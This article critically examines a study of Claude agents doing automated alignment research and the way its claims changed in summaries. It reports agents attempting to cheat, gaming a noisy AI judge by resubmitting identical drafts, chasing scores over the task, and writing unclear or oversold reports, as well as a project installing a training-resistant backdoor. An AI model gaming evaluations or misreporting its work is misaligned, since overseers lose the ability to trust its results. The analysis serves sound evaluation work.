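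The agents seem to benefit from reading each other's results. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But they ran each setup only once for this comparison, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than this drop, so the result is only suggestive.

### What the agents achieved

Scores in this study measure how much of a model's "safety gap" a method closes. If an untrained model scores 50% on a benchmark and a method raises this to 75%, the method has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents' score for each behavior combined three to five benchmarks. Their best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored).

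For all ten behaviors, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly held up in simulated conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version. A monitor found that the agents tried to cheat in 2.4% of their 1,601 attempts, and none of these attempts became a reported result.

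Chen, Wen and Kirchner respond to Bowkis and colleagues. They accept that automating research can be dangerous when people have to judge the results, but consider their own task comparatively safe because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

This answers part of the argument, because an agent can't persuade the evaluator with a well-written but wrong report. But a benchmark is still a proxy, and some of the study's own experiments show that it can be a badly misleading one. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, meaning the model got worse on the third.

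In another run, the highest-scoring method would have more than doubled the best accepted score, but the system rejected it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. Using several benchmarks, a hidden test and a check for refusals is a sensible defense, but it catches only side effects that someone thought of in advance. Deciding what to check is one of the judgments that benchmarks don't replace.

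Language models grade some of the benchmarks, so the benchmarks also depend partly on AI judgment. Claude models did the research, monitored it and ran the Petri audits, so a shared blind spot could affect all three. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their tests are only proxies and that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

### Following one claim from the paper to the news

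The study also compared the agents with people. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, proposed training methods, spending up to eight hours on each idea. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten behaviors. The team implemented each idea and scored it on the same benchmarks. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviors.

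In the results section, Chen, Wen and Kirchner give two reasons for caution. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, so their result is not directly comparable with the agents'. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, which biases it upward. The table shows where these caveats still appear.

| Where | Wording | People couldn't revise | Best of 150 is biased |
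|---|---|---|---|
| Results section | The best AI method closes more of the gap than the best human idea | Included | Included |
| List of contributions, August PDF | AI methods "can outperform one-shot ideas" | Implied by "one-shot" | Omitted |
| Abstract | Human methods "underperform the best AAR methods" (AAR means automated alignment researcher) | Omitted | Omitted |
| Paper's conclusion | AI methods "outperform ideas from 28 experienced researchers" | Omitted | Omitted |
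| Anthropic's summary page | Claude "outscored 28 human safety researchers" | Included | Omitted |

Anthropic's summary page, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), is more careful about this claim than the abstract is. It explains that people couldn't revise their ideas and concludes, as the paper does, only that agents could find promising methods for people to refine. It also keeps several other caveats, including that the tests are only proxies for real-world behavior and that nobody checked whether the improvements survive further training.

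However, the summary omits the selection bias, and its chart shows a much larger difference than a comparison of the best methods would. For deception, the chart compares 85% for the agents with 20% for people. The 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. In the text, Anthropic compares the best with the best and finds that Claude did 20% better. This matches a chart in the paper's August PDF, which shows the agents' best method at 82% and two labeled human ideas at 51% and 68%. The gap between the best results is then about 14 percentage points, compared with 65 in the summary's chart.

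A smaller change is in the time the agents took to beat people. A heading in the paper's results section gives it as "on average within six hours", but the average was 6.4 hours (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 10.9). On three of the seven behaviors, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check that the model had kept its general abilities. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

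The claim about general abilities changed more. In an appendix, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten of the reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the test would usually miss any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. They write that this check "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged". In the web version's abstract, this becomes "largely preserving general capability". The PDF's abstract omits "largely", and according to the summary page, Claude's fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

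If the methods made no difference and the tests were independent, all ten scores would fall by chance about one time in 1,000. The tests aren't fully independent, because the ten runs shared five starting models and the same 200 prompts, but a small real loss still seems likely. Anthropic warns that the methods may have harmed abilities that nobody measured, but the team did measure instruction-following.

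On the summary page, Anthropic also calls Sonnet 5's training data about 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. That figure isn't in the web version of the paper, which compares the data with two published training pipelines that used 100 to 1,000 times more data. Both comparisons could be right, but a reader can't check the larger one against the paper.

The New Stack, a technology news site, omits the human comparison from its headline, as relayed by the aggregator Four Signals in *Anthropic's Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026). "Fixed" is too strong, since the best method for sycophancy left 74% of the gap open. But the headline also mentions the attempts to cheat, so it doesn't report only good news. One headline is little evidence about news coverage as a whole, and it doesn't show whether the article kept the caveats.

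### How much the best of 150 overstates a result

Suppose that 150 methods are equally good, and that each score differs from the true value by a random error. Some methods will be lucky, and the leaderboard will put the luckiest first. To estimate how lucky, let Φ(*z*) be the probability that one score is less than *z* standard errors above the truth, assuming normally distributed errors. The probability that all 150 scores are below that level is Φ(*z*)¹⁵⁰. The best score has an even chance of being above or below it when

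Φ(*z*) = 0.5^(1/150) ≈ 0.9954

which gives *z* ≈ 2.6. So the best of 150 equally good methods will typically score about 2.6 standard errors too high. The bias grows quickly at first and then slowly:

| Number of methods | Typical error in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 6 | 1.2 standard errors |
| 50 | 2.2 standard errors |
| 150 | 2.6 standard errors |
| 1,600 | 3.3 standard errors |

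To turn this into percentage points, suppose four benchmarks have 200 questions each, about the average size in the study. Suppose also that an untrained model gets 50% on each, and every method truly raises this to 75%, closing half the gap. The standard error of the combined score is about 3 points, so the winner would appear to close about 58% of the gap instead of 50%.

The real bias could be smaller, because the methods weren't equally good and their errors were probably correlated, since all of them were tested on the same questions. It could also be larger, because this calculation ignores the randomness in training. Luck also raises the score of the best of six human ideas, though by less. On these assumptions, luck would give the agents an advantage of about 4 points, which is too little to explain a 14-point difference on deception or the much larger one on jailbreaks (67% against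 10%). The agents' best methods probably did beat the best human ideas, but by somewhat less than the published margins.

The researchers' inability to revise their methods seems a bigger problem than luck. A method scores zero unless it improves every benchmark, and an agent that gets a zero can fix the problem and try again.

An unequal comparison can still be useful to someone deciding how to spend money. Five agents running for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, not counting the GPUs, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200. A funder can reasonably compare the agents' roughly 150 tested methods with the researcher's one untested idea, but this comparison can't show that the agents are better researchers.

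Repeating the whole search doesn't remove the bias, because each run again reports its luckiest method, so the 85% average for deception has the same problem as the 82% from one run. The remedy is to test the winner on something that played no part in choosing it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used Petri this way, so the finding that their methods improve on untrained models doesn't depend on lucky scores. The human comparison had no such test.

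The Petri scores also suggest that ranking first on a leaderboard can mean little. On Petri's 10-point scale, where lower is safer, the winning method for deception scored 5.7 and a method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4, a difference well within the margin of error. For prompt injection, the winner was slightly better, at 2.1 against 2.5. One would expect this if the later gains were mostly luck or benchmark-specific tricks, but with only four methods audited for each behavior, it could also be chance.

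### Looking inside the runs

A score and a written report can both give the wrong impression of what agents did. Arcadia Impact, whose alignment team runs similar groups of four to six Claude agents with a shared leaderboard, examined three of its own projects in detail. Its main tool is a check-in, in which the team copies an agent's conversation partway through a run and asks the copy what it is working on. Another model then rates how well the agent's goal and behavior match what the researcher wanted.

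In the first project, agents taught a model invented combinations of concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed that some agents had spent part of their time trying to raise the score instead of doing the task, though this didn't spoil the overall result.

In the second, agents tried to install a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off) that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, then invented harder tests and found a method that worked. The team considers this by far its most successful run, even though the official score couldn't show the improvement. But as in other runs, the agents' descriptions of their work gradually became almost impossible to understand.

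In the third project, agents had to collect evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers. An AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions the post had barely changed, because the agents had noticed that the scores were noisy and deliberately exploited the best-of-many effect by resubmitting the same text in the hope of getting a high score by chance. The team repeated the run, and the researcher dismissed the repeat as worthless, but the check-ins showed periods of real work, including one agent collecting and analyzing forum posts.

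The researchers' impressions were too favorable in one project and too harsh in another. The team suspects that people who ask an AI system to analyze the logs will mostly tell it to look for what they expect to find. Check-ins are most useful for deciding which parts of the logs to read. They are not conclusive either, because an agent can give a false account and the question may change the answer.

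Three projects from one team can't show how common any of this is. They do suggest a way to test reports that have become hard to follow, which is to score a separate agent's attempt to build the method from the text alone. If the attempt fails, the report has probably left out something important.

### A checklist for the reader

A reader deciding whether to rely on a report can ask these questions in order and stop at the first answer that rules the report out for that decision.

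1. What exactly does the decision require? Write the claim down before reading, with the models and conditions it has to cover.
2. What does the results section claim? Find the numbers and caveats there and in the appendices, and compare them with the abstract and any summary. If they differ, use the results section.
3. What did the study measure, and what did someone infer from it? Try to describe an unsafe model that would pass the same tests. If that is easy, the tests don't support a claim that a model is safe.
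4. How many attempts preceded the reported one? If there were more than a handful, look for a test that played no part in choosing the winner. Without one, treat the size of the effect as an upper estimate.
5. Is the comparison fair? Check that it sets the best against the best or the average against the average, and that both sides had the same chances to revise.
6. Who checked the work? A monitor built on the same model as the researcher may miss the same errors. Agents also tend to oversell unfinished work, so someone should compare the report with the logs.
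7. What do the raw runs look like? Read a few chosen at random and a few where the score jumped. If nobody can explain what an agent did, don't rely on its description.
8. How many independent studies are there? Group the reports by root source, then work out what would be left if their most important shared assumption were false.
9. What happens if the report is wrong? When a mistake is cheap and easy to reverse, trying the method may be the best way to check it. When it isn't, ask for a replication by people who use different models and methods.

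Whether the Anthropic study provides enough evidence depends on the decision. A company that wants to reduce sycophancy in a small model has good reason to try an automated search, because it can test the result itself. A research manager who wants to replace experienced researchers with agents needs a study in which the human researchers can revise their ideas too. Someone deciding whether a frontier model is safe to deploy would need a different kind of evidence, since closing 65% of a gap on an automated audit is weak evidence of how the model would behave when it could do serious harm.
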